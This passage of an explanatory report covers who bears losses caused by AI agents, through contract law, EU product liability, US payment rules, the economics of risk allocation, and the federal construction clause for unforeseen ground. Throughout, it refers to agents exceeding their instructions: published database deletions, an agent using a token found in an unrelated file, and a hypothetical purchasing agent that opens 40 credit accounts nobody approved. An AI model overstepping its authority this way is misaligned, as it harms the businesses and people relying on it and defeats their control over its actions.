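So a retailer with an unusual exposure, such as a single customer who will leave after one late delivery, should tell the vendor in writing before they sign. This takes little effort and may let the retailer recover a loss it otherwise couldn't, though the vendor may raise its price in response.

Hadley is a default rule, and most contracts now in use narrow it further. English courts have traditionally read "consequential loss" to mean only Hadley's second kind of loss, so an exclusion that uses only that term may leave the customer's ordinary lost profit recoverable.

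### Limits on unfair terms

The first mandatory rules to check are those that limit disclaimers and caps. These rules protect consumers most. In the EU and the UK, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. UK law also gives consumers rights over the quality of digital content they pay for, and a trader cannot exclude those rights. If a company sells an AI agent to a UK consumer entirely "as is", a court will therefore disregard part of that disclaimer.

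Businesses get less help, although English law gives them some. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, no business can exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. When a supplier contracts on its own standard terms, its caps and exclusions must also be reasonable. Two software cases show how differently that test can turn out:

- In St Albans v International Computers (1996), a council lost more than £1 million after faulty software overstated its population. The supplier had capped its liability at £100,000 but was insured for £50 million. The courts refused to enforce the cap.
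- In Watford Electronics v Sanderson (2001), the Court of Appeal enforced a cap at the price of the system, although the customer claimed several million pounds. Both were experienced businesses that had negotiated the terms.

A court is therefore more likely to uphold an agent vendor's cap of one year's fees if the parties really negotiated it than if it appears in a click-through contract with a small customer. Insurance can weaken the vendor's position, because a court may ask why a company insured for millions limited its liability to thousands. The act generally does not apply to international supplies of goods, or where English law governs only because the parties chose it, so many technology contracts fall outside it. German courts go further than English ones and strike down many exclusions in standard terms between businesses.

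US law gives companies more freedom. Courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but they seldom find one in a contract between businesses. However, California courts will not enforce a term that frees a party from responsibility for its own fraud or willful injury, and New York courts will not apply a liability cap to gross negligence. Courts in several countries may also refuse to enforce an indemnity for a regulator's fine, particularly if the company was at fault.

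This gives the retailer some leverage but no certainty. If a court struck down the cap, the retailer's recovery could rise from $0.4 million to $1.8 million, or more if the exclusions failed too, but it would still have to prove a breach.

### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes a manufacturer liable to some victims for damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products remain under the 1985 rules. Each member state has to put the directive into its own law, so a company should also check the national statute.

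Software now counts as a product however the supplier delivers it, including as an online service, unless it is open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An agent vendor can be liable as manufacturer of the whole product, and a model developer as manufacturer of a component. The victim can claim the full amount from either, without having to bring claims through the chain of contracts.

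A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the product can reasonably be expected to be used and its ability to keep learning after release, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) also notes. If a manufacturer fails to hand over evidence that a court has ordered, the court presumes that the product is defective, so a vendor that keeps its logs secret could lose the case.

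The manufacturer has a defense if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect. This defense covers less unforeseeable behavior than it may seem to, because courts look at the best knowledge available anywhere, not just what this manufacturer knew. The relevant time includes any period in which the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a vendor that still updates its agent cannot rely only on what was known on the day of release. Member states can also restrict or remove the defense in some circumstances.

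The defense also concerns the defect, which may be discoverable even if the particular accident is unpredictable. A vendor could discover by testing that its agent uses any credentials it comes across, even though nobody could have predicted that an agent would find a token in an unrelated file at PocketOS. After the published deletions of 2025 and 2026, a vendor would struggle to argue that the defect behind a data loss was undiscoverable.

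Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property, or destruction of data, not for purely financial loss. It excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. The retailer could not recover any of its $3.0 million under these rules, and PocketOS could not have recovered for its database. A student whose agent deletes a dissertation has a better case, if a court accepts that the dissertation was not data used for work.

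Where the directive applies, no contract can limit or exclude liability to the injured person, but the companies can still divide the cost among themselves. A vendor that has paid a victim can seek recourse against the model developer under national law, and an indemnity can fix each company's share in advance. If a micro or small enterprise supplied a software component, the directive expressly lets the manufacturer that used it waive its right of recourse against that supplier. National law determines whether a large model developer could obtain the same waiver.

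### Claims from people outside the contract

Where the directive doesn't apply, a person without a contract usually has to prove negligence. The European Commission proposed common rules to make negligence easier to prove in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in their defense that the AI itself caused the harm. This account comes from PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz.

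The statute prevents a vendor in California from defending itself by saying that the agent acted alone, but it creates no new claim. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its own conduct did not cause it, or that somebody else shares the fault. Much of the argument will therefore be about whether a competent vendor would have expected the agent to act as it did.

Blycha and colleagues think that this argument should usually fail too. They point out that negligence requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. Because agents have exceeded their instructions in published incidents, they conclude that an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. This is persuasive for a deleted database but less so for a kind of harm that no one has reported, because a company that knows only that agents are unpredictable has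 little idea which precautions to take. Blycha and colleagues also promote a legal control system they designed, which gives them a reason to stress the dangers of doing without one.

A vendor can be sued directly even when it sold its agent to another business. PYMNTS reports that a US court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that the software acted as the employers' agent. A contract term making the employer responsible for compliance would not have stopped an applicant from suing Workday. It could only help Workday recover its losses from the employer afterwards.

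The owner of a system may also object to an agent entering it. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from customers' Amazon accounts. The agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. By June the case was before a federal appeals court. Until the case is resolved, a deployer should not assume that its own permission makes an agent's access lawful.

In England and Wales, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how the law applies to new technology, consulted on a draft statement about AI harms in January 2026. The draft treats AI as having no legal personality, so an AI system cannot be liable for anything. Under the draft, a company also cannot be vicariously liable for an AI system, meaning liable without fault, as an employer is for an employee. Here the draft departs from Schneier's comparison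 with human agents. A victim would have to show that a person or company was careless, or rely on a contract or statute.

The taskforce's statements do not bind courts, though judges have followed an earlier one on crypto-assets. The draft also cannot settle in advance how much testing a court will expect from a developer or how much supervision it will expect from a deployer. English law is also unsettled on whether software by itself is a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so a British victim may have a weaker claim than an EU one.

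The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would go much further. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). As of 4 December 2026 it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so it should not affect today's prices much. But parties signing a contract that will run for several years could agree now on who pays if such a law passes.

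### Payments by an agent the customer authorized

US payment law gives consumers protections that a contract can't waive, but an exception may leave out transfers made by an AI agent. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rule, Regulation E, limit what a consumer can lose to an unauthorized transfer. For a lost or stolen card, the limit is usually $50 if the customer reports the loss within two business days, as Colliander explains. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if it was made by someone the customer gave access to, unless the customer had already told the bank that the person was no longer authorized.

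The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) concludes that customers may therefore be liable for their agents' mistakes. The conclusion suits the banks the association represents, but it follows from the exception if an agent counts as a person. Whether it does is debatable, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, and software is neither. A bank would reply that the customer gave the login to the agent vendor, which is an organization. According to Colliander, no court or regulator had decided the question by late November 2026.

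If the exception applies to an agent that sends $5,000 to a stranger by mistake, the customer may have no protection under the act. If the exception does not apply, the bank may have to refund nearly all of the money regardless of its contract terms, because a consumer cannot waive rights under the act.

The customer has a stronger case if a criminal steals the password from the agent vendor. The customer gave access to the vendor, not the thief, so there is a strong argument that the transfer was unauthorized. If so, the act would override Citi's term on leaked login details. Wells Fargo's terms raise a different problem because they require customers to keep proof that they have withdrawn an agent's authority, whereas the act refers only to notifying the bank.

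The act covers accounts held for personal or household purposes. Business accounts fall under different law, which often lets a bank hold the customer to a payment that passed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure. A payment that an agent makes with the company's real credentials would normally pass. Card networks voluntarily give cardholders more protection than federal law requires, but the Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may send payments through newer systems that don't offer this extra protection.

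Regulators have been slow to close the gap. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that federal banking agencies had left agents out of their guidance that year, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026), published in June, describes a congressional hearing where even a representative of the Bank Policy Institute, a banking group, treated an agent's unauthorized payment as a question that Congress and regulators should consider.

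The banks' new terms have attracted more attention. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) noted that regulators were reportedly examining whether lenders were treating customers unfairly, and California's inquiry became public the next day. Neither report is a finding against a bank. Customers should assume for now that the terms will apply to an agent's honest mistake, but banks should allow for the possibility that the terms won't survive a challenge.

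### Which losses a contract can move

A contract can usually determine which company finally pays, provided that company is solvent, but it has much less effect on the rights of the person who was harmed.

| Loss | Between the companies | Against the person harmed |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's own loss, such as unwanted stock or lost profit | Movable, within the limits on unfair terms and deliberate harm | No outside victim |
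| The price of goods an agent ordered | The vendor can agree to reimburse the deployer | The deployer still owes the supplier, unless the supplier agreed otherwise or a rule on mistake applies |
| Injury, or damage to private property or data, from a defective agent in the EU | Movable through recourse or an indemnity | Cannot be excluded or capped |
| A consumer misled by a company's chatbot | Usually movable | The company remains liable if it was careless, and consumer law restricts disclaimers |
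| A job applicant rejected because of bias | Often movable through an indemnity | The companies' contract does not bind the applicant |
| A thief's transfer from a US consumer's account | The bank and the agent vendor can divide it if they have a contract | Federal limits probably protect the customer, who cannot waive them |
| A mistaken transfer by an agent to which a US consumer gave access | The same | Unsettled, and the customer may bear it |

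## Choosing who should bear the risk

A contract between two companies can assign most of the losses from an AI agent to either one. Economists who study contracts would assign them to whichever company makes the total cost lowest, counting the precautions, the losses that happen anyway and the expense of carrying the risk. Both companies should care about this total, because a company that takes on a risk will usually charge for it. A deployer therefore gains from moving a risk to its vendor only if the vendor can handle it for less.

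### Prevention, insurance and control

*Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972), the Spanish version of a Yale Law Journal article, begins with a flaw in the ordinary negligence rule. Suppose one person can prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim can prevent it for $50. If a careless victim loses the right to claim, the first person may do nothing and rely on the victim to spend the $50. The accident doesn't happen, but preventing it costs $45 more than necessary.

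Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's alternative, the court asks which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. That party, the cheapest cost avoider, pays even if it was not careless. The court does not have to work out whether a precaution was worth its cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff concede in a footnote that the party that knows most may not be the one best able to act, in which case the court has to weigh one advantage against the other.

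They also explain when a warning moves responsibility to the user. In their example, a product causes the user's leg to come off in 0.0001 percent of cases. A warning is of little use to people who cannot tell whether they are at risk, or who have no substitute, while the manufacturer can look for a safer design. Banning certain uses may not move responsibility to the user either, because people will mow near rocks whatever the manual says. But someone who drives a lawnmower along a sidewalk can judge that risk better than the manufacturer can. A vendor's notice telling customers not to rely on an agent resembles the warning about the leg because it does not help them identify which tasks will go wrong.

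Some losses are too expensive to prevent, so *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law* (Posner and Rosenfield, 1977) also considers who can insure against them. It defines the superior risk bearer as the party that can prevent a loss or insure against it more cheaply. Insurance here includes saving for a loss and spreading it over many customers. The cheaper insurer is the party that can better estimate the chance and size of the loss and pool it with other risks at lower cost.

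Posner and Rosenfield wanted courts to use this test when performance became impossible and the contract did not settle who bore the risk. Companies don't seem to want courts to do this. *The Impossibility Doctrine in Commercial Contracts* (Benoliel, 2020) examined 1,926 contracts filed with the US securities regulator and found that most parties did not adopt the test. *The Impossibility of Simple Models of Impossibility in Contract Law* (Bayern, 2019) reports that most kept the traditional legal rule and that none of the others expressly referred to a superior risk bearer. These findings are good evidence against leaving the question to a judge after the loss, but weaker evidence against using the test beforehand, because companies could have considered the same things when they set their prices and wrote specific clauses.

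Johnston (2025), in *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse*, also prefers clear rules. US courts rarely accepted pandemic restrictions as an excuse for nonperformance, and when they did, they relied on a force majeure clause. Johnston thinks this is probably efficient, partly because it leaves less room for strategic behavior.

Construction lawyers use a longer list of tests by Max Abrahamson, who first published them in 1973 and 1974, according to HHQ's *Risk Management and Risk Allocation in Construction Contracts*, and restated them in 1984. As White & Case's *Allocation of risk in construction contracts* summarizes them, they favor giving a risk to a party in these situations:

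- The party controls the risk.
- The party can transfer the risk, for example through insurance, and that is the most economical way to deal with it.
- Most of the economic benefit of controlling the risk goes to that party. (HHQ's version refers to the benefit of running the risk.)
- Giving the party the risk promotes efficiency, including planning, incentives and innovation.
- The loss falls on that party first, and there is no good reason or practical way to move it.

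### Developers, deployers and users

The table applies the main questions to an AI agent.

| Question | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can prevent the loss? | Trains, tests and updates the agent | Sets permissions, spending limits and approvals | Words the request and sometimes chooses the agent |
| Who can estimate it? | Sees failures across many customers | Knows what a failure would cost its business | Usually knows little about either |
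| Who can carry it? | Can spread it over many customers, unless they all suffer it together | Depends on its size and insurance | Rarely can |
| Who benefits from the activity? | Earns the fee | Saves labor and time | Saves time |

The answers often conflict. A start-up may be the only company that can fix its agent, which makes it the cheapest cost avoider, but a single $3.0 million claim could bankrupt it. In the purchasing-agent example, the vendor can better estimate how often agents misbehave, and the retailer can better estimate what unwanted orders would cost. Posner and Rosenfield's test requires both estimates. Abrahamson's question about benefit probably favors leaving the loss with the retailer, although the vendor also profits from the purchases.

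The hardest question is who controls the agent. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any method, whether it must report or seek consent, whether it may delegate to other agents, and whether the user can monitor it and intervene. The answers help show who has control. A retailer that receives an alert for every new credit account and can freeze the account has some control, while one that receives a monthly summary has almost none. Kolt also doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act very quickly and make decisions people cannot interpret. A deployer's right to supervise an agent is therefore weak evidence of control.

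Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, argue that the cheapest-cost-avoider test favors placing the risk on AI providers, because users may be unable to recognize or correct a defect. They also see why providers resist taking on a risk they cannot quantify. They conclude that the parties need a contract to divide the liability, but that courts and legislators first have to clarify who is liable when there is no contract.

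People who agree that the cheapest cost avoider should bear a risk can still disagree about who that is. Sharkey (2024) describes a US Supreme Court case about a manufacturer whose bare metal equipment, such as a turbine, contained another company's asbestos part. The court split six to three over who should warn users, although both sides asked who was the cheapest cost avoider. The majority thought that a product manufacturer would often be better placed than a parts manufacturer to warn about the combined product. By the same reasoning, an agent vendor that combines a model with tools and instructions may be better placed than the model developer to discover what the combination does, but the vendor may have to ask the developer to change the model.

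### Risks that nobody has imagined

These tests seem useless for a risk that nobody has thought of, since no one can estimate it, insure it or guard against it. GovAI's *Stable Agreements*, a report on contracts about advanced AI, illustrates the problem with a die that is hidden in a bag and has an unknown number of sides.

George Triantis answered this objection in 1992. Parties can allocate an unknown risk by including it in a broader class of risks they do know about. For example, a farmer who promises wheat at a fixed price bears the risk of higher costs from any cause, including a plant disease nobody has discovered yet. Likewise, a clause that makes the vendor pay for "orders the retailer did not approve" would cover the 40 credit accounts, even though neither company had foreseen them.

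This convincingly answers the claim that such risks cannot be allocated, but it helps less with pricing them. A vendor may know how often its agents order the wrong size or order twice, and still have little idea what an agent that borrows money is likely to cost. One unknown event could cost more than all the familiar mistakes combined. Limiting the amount at stake would help more than listing more causes. If the agent's credentials stop working once its orders reach $200,000 in a week, both companies know something about the worst case without knowing how it might happen.

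Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that, in theory, the parties to a contract can do just as well even if they cannot describe future events in advance. Their model assumes that the parties know how much the possible outcomes would be worth to them and how likely each one is. The parties can then write a contract about those values and describe the event after it happens, using a procedure that rewards honest reports.

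The model's assumptions are demanding. The companies would have to agree on the odds, and in the earlier data-deletion example the expected cost ranged from $5,000 to $500,000 a year. The simplest version also assumes they won't renegotiate later. But the model does separate the problem of describing a loss from the problem of pricing it, and pricing looks like the bigger obstacle for AI agents.

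Other work on incomplete contracts focuses on who has the right to decide when the contract doesn't cover a situation. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this research to AI in 2019, in an article that Kolt ranks among the most important on the subject. They likened the goal given to an AI system to an incomplete contract. People fill the gaps in their contracts with shared norms and terms that courts imply, and an AI system needs a comparable way to fill the gaps in its instructions.

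A human buyer told to keep the shelves full would probably call the boss before opening a third credit account, let alone a fortieth. Gabison and Xian think it would be impossibly expensive to anticipate every such situation in an agent's instructions. The vendor could therefore bear unforeseen losses when the agent ignores a norm that any competent buyer would follow, and the retailer could bear them when the agent breaks an unusual house rule that nobody gave it. Lawyers would still argue about borderline cases, but this division matches what each company can teach the agent.

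### When both sides can reduce the loss

Suppose the retailer's $3.0 million loss has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. The vendor can halve that chance for $4,000 a year by testing the agent in simulated shortages. The retailer can reduce the loss to $0.6 million for $20,000 a year by paying someone to review orders and stop the agent if necessary. These figures are all invented.

| Who takes care | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total yearly cost |
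|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Vendor only | $4,000 | $30,000 | $34,000 |
| Retailer only | $20,000 | $12,000 | $32,000 |
| Both | $24,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 |

In this example, it is cheapest for both companies to act, but no percentage split of the loss gives both enough reason to do so. A split is still the natural compromise, and sharing risk has respectable support. According to CPR's *Construction Briefing*, the principles that the US construction industry has recognized since a 1979 conference include sharing many risks.

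If the retailer already reviews orders, the vendor's testing reduces the expected loss from $12,000 to $6,000. The vendor will spend $4,000 on testing only if it bears at least two thirds of the loss, because two thirds of the $6,000 saving is $4,000. If the vendor already tests, the retailer's review reduces the expected loss from $30,000 to $6,000. The retailer will spend $20,000 on the review only if it bears at least five sixths of the loss, because five sixths of the $24,000 saving is $20,000. The two shares add up to 150 percent of the loss.

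With an equal split, each company would prefer the other to do the work. The vendor would save only $3,000 by testing if the retailer were reviewing orders, and the retailer would save only $12,000 by reviewing orders if the vendor were testing. One of them would probably act, but if each relied on the other, neither would, and the yearly cost would be $60,000.

Bengt Holmström proved a more general result in 1982. When people produce something together and nobody can observe each person's effort, dividing the whole result among them generally leaves somebody with too little reason to work. One solution is to have an outsider collect a penalty when the result is bad, so that the team loses more than the value of the damage. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998), which analyzes yes-or-no precautions, also includes rules under which some parties pay more than the full cost of an accident.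 But two companies are unlikely to sign a contract that pays an outsider, and if they did, they would be tempted to cancel the penalty and keep the money.

Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross found the same problem in product warranties in 1985. Buyers have less reason to take care of a product if it has a full warranty, and the manufacturer has less reason to make it well if it has none. Their model helps explain why many warranties cover only part of a loss, although both sides then still take less care than they ideally would.

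A contract can do better if someone can check one of the precautions. The contract should require that precaution and make the other company carry the remaining loss, which gives that company a reason to take care. If someone can check the vendor's testing, the contract should require it and leave the loss with the retailer, which will then review orders without being required to. If someone can check the retailer's review instead, the contract should require that and leave the loss with the vendor, which will then test. Either arrangement costs $30,000 a year.

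The duty should usually go to the company whose precaution is easier to check. The retailer's review leaves a record of who looked at which orders. The vendor can produce a test report too, but a thousand simulated shortages prove little if they are all alike. A breach by the retailer is also easier to price. If the retailer skips the review, the contract can make it bear the extra $2.4 million, an expected cost of $24,000 a year, which is more than the $20,000 it saves. If the vendor skips a test, nobody can tell whether the test would have prevented the accident.

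In this example, the vendor should therefore bear the remaining $0.6 million loss, and the retailer should have a duty to review orders. With 100 similar customers, the vendor would expect one such loss a year, equal to 1.5 percent of its $40 million revenue. This assumes that one faulty update does not cause losses at many customers at once.

If the vendor bears the loss, it should also charge for that risk by the task instead of in a flat fee. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* explains that someone who does not pay for accidents may take proper care and still do too much of the risky activity. Under a flat fee, the retailer has little reason to limit how much work it gives the agent, because extra tasks add risk without raising its bill. In the example, the expected loss of $6,000 comes to 1.2 cents for each of the 500,000 tasks.

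The companies could also divide the loss by amount. If the vendor paid the first $500,000 of any loss and the retailer paid the rest, testing would save the vendor $5,000 and reviewing orders would save the retailer $24,000, so both would act even without a duty to do so. This works because testing changes how often the loss happens and the review changes how large it is. An ordinary liability cap is different because, under standard terms, the vendor pays nothing until the retailer proves a breach. The vendor's share would have to be between $400,000 and $1.0 million, a range the companies could not calculate without trustworthy figures.

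They probably will not have such figures. If the yearly chance of the loss is 1 percent instead of 2 percent, it is cheapest for the vendor to act alone, at a total cost of $19,000, compared with $26,000 if the retailer acts alone and $27,000 if both act. A modest error in the estimate can therefore change which company should take precautions. This supports Calabresi and Hirschoff's preference for giving the loss to the party that can best find out which precautions are worthwhile, since that party can adjust them as it learns more.

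The cost of checking also matters. At a 2 percent chance, having both companies act saves only $2,000 a year compared with leaving everything to the retailer. If the retailer carries the loss and has to pay an auditor $5,000 to inspect the vendor's testing, it would do better to skip the audit.

### Poor vendors, weak customers and unknown odds

A vendor with only $300,000 can lose no more than that, even if the contract makes it liable for the full loss. Testing then reduces the vendor's own expected loss by at most $3,000 a year, so it will not spend $4,000 on testing. A contract can require such a vendor to buy insurance or provide a guarantee from a parent company. If neither is available, the retailer should probably bear the loss and require the vendor to test, even though it is hard to check whether the vendor has done so.

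Unequal bargaining power can also put a risk on the wrong party. The Construction Industry Institute's *Contracting to Appropriately Allocate Risk* describes owners who push risk onto the main contractor, which pushes it onto smaller companies, so that those with the least control often carry the most risk. Niemistö, Perotti and Schneller, however, report in *Unforeseen circumstances and contract rebalancing* that commercial contracts often assign project risks to the party best able to avoid or mitigate them.

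In theory, a powerful company should still want the cheapest allocation of risk, because it can use its power to get a better price instead. But this works only if the weaker company understands the risk and can price it. A small retailer that clicks through a vendor's standard terms will not ask for a discount in return for liability it never noticed, and the vendor, without that liability, may skip testing that would have saved more than it cost.

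Many people also dislike unknown odds more than known ones. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated this in 1961 with two urns, one containing 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other containing 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever color wins. A vendor with the same attitude might price the data-deletion risk at the top of its range, and the retailer may be just as reluctant to carry it. Sharing incident records could help more than arguing about the clause, because the records could narrow that range and lower the cost of the risk for whoever takes it.

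### Users who can neither control nor insure the risk

A consumer whose agent sends $5,000 to a stranger is usually a poor choice to bear the loss. The consumer cannot test or correct the agent and probably has no insurance for its mistakes. The vendor and the bank can do more than the consumer to prevent the mistake.

The banks can reply that they warned their customers, who could have made the payment themselves. Calabresi and Hirschoff give this argument some weight, because they think a clear warning matters more for a product with close substitutes, such as a cosmetic, than for one that may have none, such as a life-saving drug. But the customer also needs to be able to identify the danger, and a general warning about AI agents does not help a customer tell a reliable agent from a bad one.

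*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a user, an agent provider and a platform, such as a bank or shop, where the user has an account. If the platform can block any agent, the user and the provider invest too little in automation because the platform might shut them out after they have spent the money. If users have an unconditional right to bring in agents, providers invest too little in safety because part of the harm falls on the platform and on other people. Certification might help with both problems.

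Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation as a compromise. The platform would have to admit an agent that met verifiable standards, such as explicit permission from the user, a way to withdraw it, records for auditors, limits on request rates, and security. It could still refuse any other agent. In their simulations, this arrangement wastes less value than either extreme, but they chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from a real dispute.

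The proposal would also affect who is best placed to pay. A bank that had to admit certified agents would lose some control over which agents its customers used, which would strengthen the argument for making the agent provider pay for an agent's mistakes. The bank would still be responsible for what it controls, such as its own fraud checks. The customer could at least choose an agent that keeps records and obeys an order to stop, though an agent that meets those standards could still send $5,000 to the wrong person.

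## The construction clause for unforeseen ground and how it works

Neither party to a construction contract controls what lies under the site, and the contractor cannot see it until digging starts. US courts traditionally left the risk of unforeseen ground with the contractor. Since the 1920s, federal contracts have included a clause that moves much of that risk to the government. Other customers, whom construction lawyers call owners, have widely copied it.

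### The older rule

A contractor that promised to build something for a fixed price had to build it for that price, however bad the ground was. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes the Supreme Court's 1918 rule that, as long as the work is possible, a contractor that meets unforeseen difficulties "will not be excused or become entitled to additional compensation". Lorman's *Differing Site Condition Elements Applied* cites an earlier case, Simpson v. United States, from 1899. English courts took a similar view when they held the builder in Davis Contractors to its price.

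This is still the default rule in the United States. According to the National Academies' *Legal Aspects of Site Investigations*, a chapter in a 1984 study of tunneling, an owner has no legal duty to investigate the ground. If the owner doesn't investigate, the contractor must either do so or accept the risk of not knowing.

The rule is simple, and it gives contractors a reason to investigate before they bid. But they often have little time to do so, and because only one of them will win the job, the others will have paid to survey a site they never work on.

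### Why the government took on the risk

The federal government began to change the rule while standardizing its construction paperwork. President Coolidge approved standard instructions for bidders on 19 November 1926, and a document from the Federal Highway Administration (1935) includes them. The standard construction contract of the same period had an article on changed conditions.

The best-known explanation of the policy came much later, in *Foster Construction C. A. and Williams Brothers Company v. United States* (1970), a decision of the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the federal government. The court reasoned that bidders without reliable information about the ground will either drill their own test holes or, more likely, add a contingency to their price, and that both make the work more expensive. The government can instead drill once, give every bidder the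 results, and promise to adjust the price if the ground turns out to be materially different, so that it pays for bad ground only when the contractor encounters it.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a site contains rock that would cost $2.0 million to remove. The average cost is $200,000, but a cautious contractor may add $350,000 to its bid, because one bad site could wipe out several years of profit. The table shows what the owner pays for this risk. (The figures are invented.)

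| Who bears the risk | If there is rock | If there is no rock | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | $350,000 | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Owner | $2.0 million | $0 | $200,000 |

The owner saves $150,000 on average by bearing the risk itself, but on a single site this is still a gamble. An owner with ten such sites would save $3.5 million in contingencies. It would lose money only if two or more sites had rock, which has a 26 percent chance if the sites are independent. With 100 sites, the chance of losing falls to about 1 percent. The argument is therefore strongest for an owner like the federal government, which builds all the time. A small town building its only bridge might sensibly prefer to pay the $350,000 contingency.

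Competition may also stop bidders from adding that much. Suppose three contractors would each charge $10 million for the job without the rock, and add $350,000, $200,000 and $50,000 for the risk. The most optimistic contractor wins at $10.05 million. If there is rock, that contractor is $1.95 million short and has a strong incentive to cut corners, look for other claims or walk away.

The National Academies' *Geotechnical Information Practices in Design-Build Projects* (2012) describes the same dilemma, in which a contractor that prices the risk may lose the job, or may win it with a contingency too small to cover the extra costs. Many sophisticated contractors refuse to bid if their risk is unlimited. So even if the clause saves an owner less than $150,000 per site, it makes the job less likely to go to whichever bidder worried least about the risk. *Differing Site Conditions*, a construction-law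 chapter, adds that the owner can compare bids more fairly if they do not contain different guesses about the ground.

Sharing one investigation saves money too. An expert witness in the Foster case estimated that a suitable study of the site would have cost about $6,000. If six contractors had each commissioned one, they would have spent $36,000 to learn roughly the same thing.

### The federal clause

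The current version is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Differing Site Conditions* (1984). The regulation is the federal government's rulebook for purchasing, and the edition in force from March 2026 keeps the 1984 wording. The clause covers two types of physical condition at the site:

- Type I conditions are hidden conditions that "differ materially from those indicated in this contract". If the drawings show rock 30 feet down and the contractor hits it at 10 feet, it may have a Type I claim.
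- Type II conditions are unknown and unusual, and differ materially from what contractors ordinarily meet in that kind of work. The contract does not have to contain any information about them.

A contractor that finds such a condition must promptly notify the government's contracting officer in writing, before disturbing it. The officer must then investigate promptly. If the condition is materially different and changes the contractor's costs or the time it needs, the contractor is entitled to an "equitable adjustment", meaning a fair change to the price, the schedule or both. The contractor cannot claim an adjustment after final payment or without having given notice, although the officer can extend the time for giving notice.

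The adjustment works in both directions, so the government can reduce the price if the ground is easier than the contract indicated. This is why the Court of Claims could say that bidders would have "no windfalls and no disasters".

The clause applies even when neither side is at fault, so an honest mistake in the drawings is enough. Early versions referred to "misrepresented conditions", but the government dropped those words long before it adopted the 1953 version that applied in Foster. The Court of Claims therefore rejected the idea that a contractor had to show that the government had misled it, deliberately or carelessly.

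The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Differing site conditions* requires federal contracting officers to use the clause in fixed-price construction contracts above a certain value and allows them to use it in smaller ones. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standardized changed condition clauses* requires a similar clause in federally funded highway projects, with some exceptions. For example, the National Academies explain that states can choose whether to include the clause when the same company designs and builds the road. The American Institute of Architects and other bodies that publish standard contracts have also modeled clauses on the federal one.

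Type I claims are much more common than Type II claims. In examples collected by the National Academies, contractors recovered money after finding mud where the contract had indicated dry ground, and hard clay where it had indicated soft mud. Another contractor had to buy extra soil because the specifications wrongly indicated that the excavated earth would be enough to fill the low parts of the site.

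Type II conditions can be less strange than frost in the tropics. In one case, the contractor expected underground water but not the unusual rate at which it flowed. But a contractor with a Type II claim has to prove what a competent contractor would normally expect, which is harder than pointing to a drawing. Ward & Berry's *Differing Site Conditions* quotes the leading test, from 2001, which requires that the contractor could not have anticipated the condition from the contract documents, its site inspection, or any general experience of working in the area.

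For both types, the difference must be material. In practice, this means that the contractor has to do more work than it would normally have expected, or use a different method. Unpleasant conditions alone do not qualify. PubKGroup's *Construction Site Was Absolute Mess* describes a contractor that complained about mud while building a Navy laboratory. The board that heard its claim agreed that the site was a mess, but rejected the claim because the site was no muddier than the contractor could have expected.

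### What a contractor has to prove

The Federal Circuit's *International Technology Corporation v. Winter* (2008) sets out four things that a contractor must prove. The Federal Circuit is the appeals court for federal contract claims. International Technology's contract did not include the clause, but the court said that the same requirements apply to a Type I claim and to a claim that the government broke the contract by misdescribing the site:

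- A reasonable contractor, reading all the contract documents together, would have understood them to describe the site conditions in a particular way.
- The contractor could not reasonably have foreseen the actual conditions from everything it knew when it bid.
- The contractor really did rely on the description.
- The actual conditions were materially different, and the contractor lost money as a result.

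The case concerned soil contaminated with pesticides at a Navy site in Stockton, California. A subcontractor, Terra Kleen, had agreed to clean the soil for a fixed price. It assumed the soil was less than 10 percent clay, because a table in an earlier report listed nine samples with 6 to 11 percent clay. The soil it treated was roughly 23 to 29 percent clay, and the work took longer and cost more.

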